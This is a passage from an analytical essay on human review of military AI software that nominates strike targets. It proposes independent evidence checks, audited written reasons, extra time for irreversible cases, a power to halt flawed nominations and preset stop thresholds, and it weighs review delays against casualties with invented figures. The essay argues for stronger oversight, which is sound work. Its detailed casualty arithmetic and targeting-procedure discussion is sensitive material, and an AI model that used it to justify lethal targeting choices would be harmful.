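The procedure can also require the approver to state a fact that supports the nomination and comes from a source other than the software. A score of 83 would not qualify, nor would the phone records used to produce it. A message of 3 October in which the nominated person reports to a squad commander might qualify, if the software had not used that message. For a building, the approver could record the date of the latest image and what it shows. At Minab, this check would have led the approver to an image of a school playground.

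Analysts should see the evidence and write down their own view before they see the score. They should also record the strongest evidence against the nomination, since people who trust a system tend not to look for evidence against it.

An experiment supports holding people accountable for accuracy. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that participants made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Cigna's monthly scorecard, by contrast, held doctors accountable for the number of cases they cleared.

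Written reasons can become another formality if approvers paste the same sentence into every file or have a chatbot write it. To catch this, a supervisor can pick a few reasons at random each day and check that the evidence they cite exists and supports the conclusion. The workload of writing reasons is manageable. The Israeli army announced roughly 430 targets a day early in the war, and at five minutes each, writing reasons for them would have taken about 36 hours, or three analysts working 12-hour shifts.

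### Irreversible harm and the power to stop

Organisations can spend less time reviewing decisions they can reverse and more on those they cannot. Suppose reviewers have 120 hours for 1,000 cases, of which 100 could cause irreversible harm. Dividing the time equally gives each case about seven minutes. If they spend two minutes on each reversible case, they have 54 minutes for each of the other 100.

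This division needs a rule based on possible harm. According to the officers, the army used the target's rank instead. Andersin suggests restricting these systems in places with many civilians and limiting them to certain tasks. For example, an army could use software to select files for review but still require two analysts to identify the person independently before any strike on a home.

Approvers also need the power to stop other cases that share a fault with the one they are reviewing. Suppose an analyst finds in one morning that the software marked three men because of second-hand phones. Rejecting those three does not correct the same mistake in the files that colleagues are approving. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a defect can pull a cord that halts the line if the team cannot fix the problem in time. The analyst needs a similar power to suspend every nomination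 that depends on phone history until someone has examined the fault.

Junior officers may hesitate to stop the process while superiors are demanding targets. The organisation can therefore decide in advance that certain results will stop it, such as precision below 85 percent in the latest sample or a catch rate below half on planted cases. Someone who is not judged by the number of strikes should decide when to restart. At Minab, the commanders who bypassed the warnings were themselves under pressure to produce targets.

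### The objection that slower checks cost lives

*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) reports that supporters of military AI claim it processes information faster, reduces human error and can limit civilian harm. Each measure above gives up some of that speed. If analysts are still reviewing a target when a rocket crew fires, people may die because of the delay. With a cap, the army may also never attack some real militants.

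How much this matters depends on what happens during the delay. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, a review catches 60 of the errors, and each strike kills the target and five people near him. The review then prevents 360 deaths and delays strikes on 900 militants. The delay leads to more deaths than the review prevents only if those militants kill, on average, more than 0.4 people each during it.

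A crew about to launch a rocket at a town might exceed that figure. A low-ranking member asleep at home almost certainly would not in one night. For comparison, the attack of 7 October killed about 1,200 people, or 0.04 people for each of Hamas's roughly 30,000 fighters. A commander may give more weight to his own side's lives than this calculation does. If he counted them ten times as heavily, the break-even point would fall to 0.04, which is still high for a single night's delay.

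The calculation favours review less if the army never gets to the delayed targets, because the militants among them remain a threat for the rest of the war. But a cap that keeps the highest-scoring people drops those least likely to be militants, and the army can raise the cap by training more analysts. Some measures add almost no delay, because analysts can carry them out before a war or while they wait for a target to come home.

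The duty to verify already allows for urgency, because less checking is feasible against a launcher preparing to fire than against a building that has stood for a decade. An army can keep a faster procedure for immediate threats if the officer who uses it records the threat and someone reviews the decision within days. The army should also count how often officers use the faster procedure. If they classify 300 of 340 strikes in a day as urgent, either the front is collapsing or they are using the exception to avoid the standard review.
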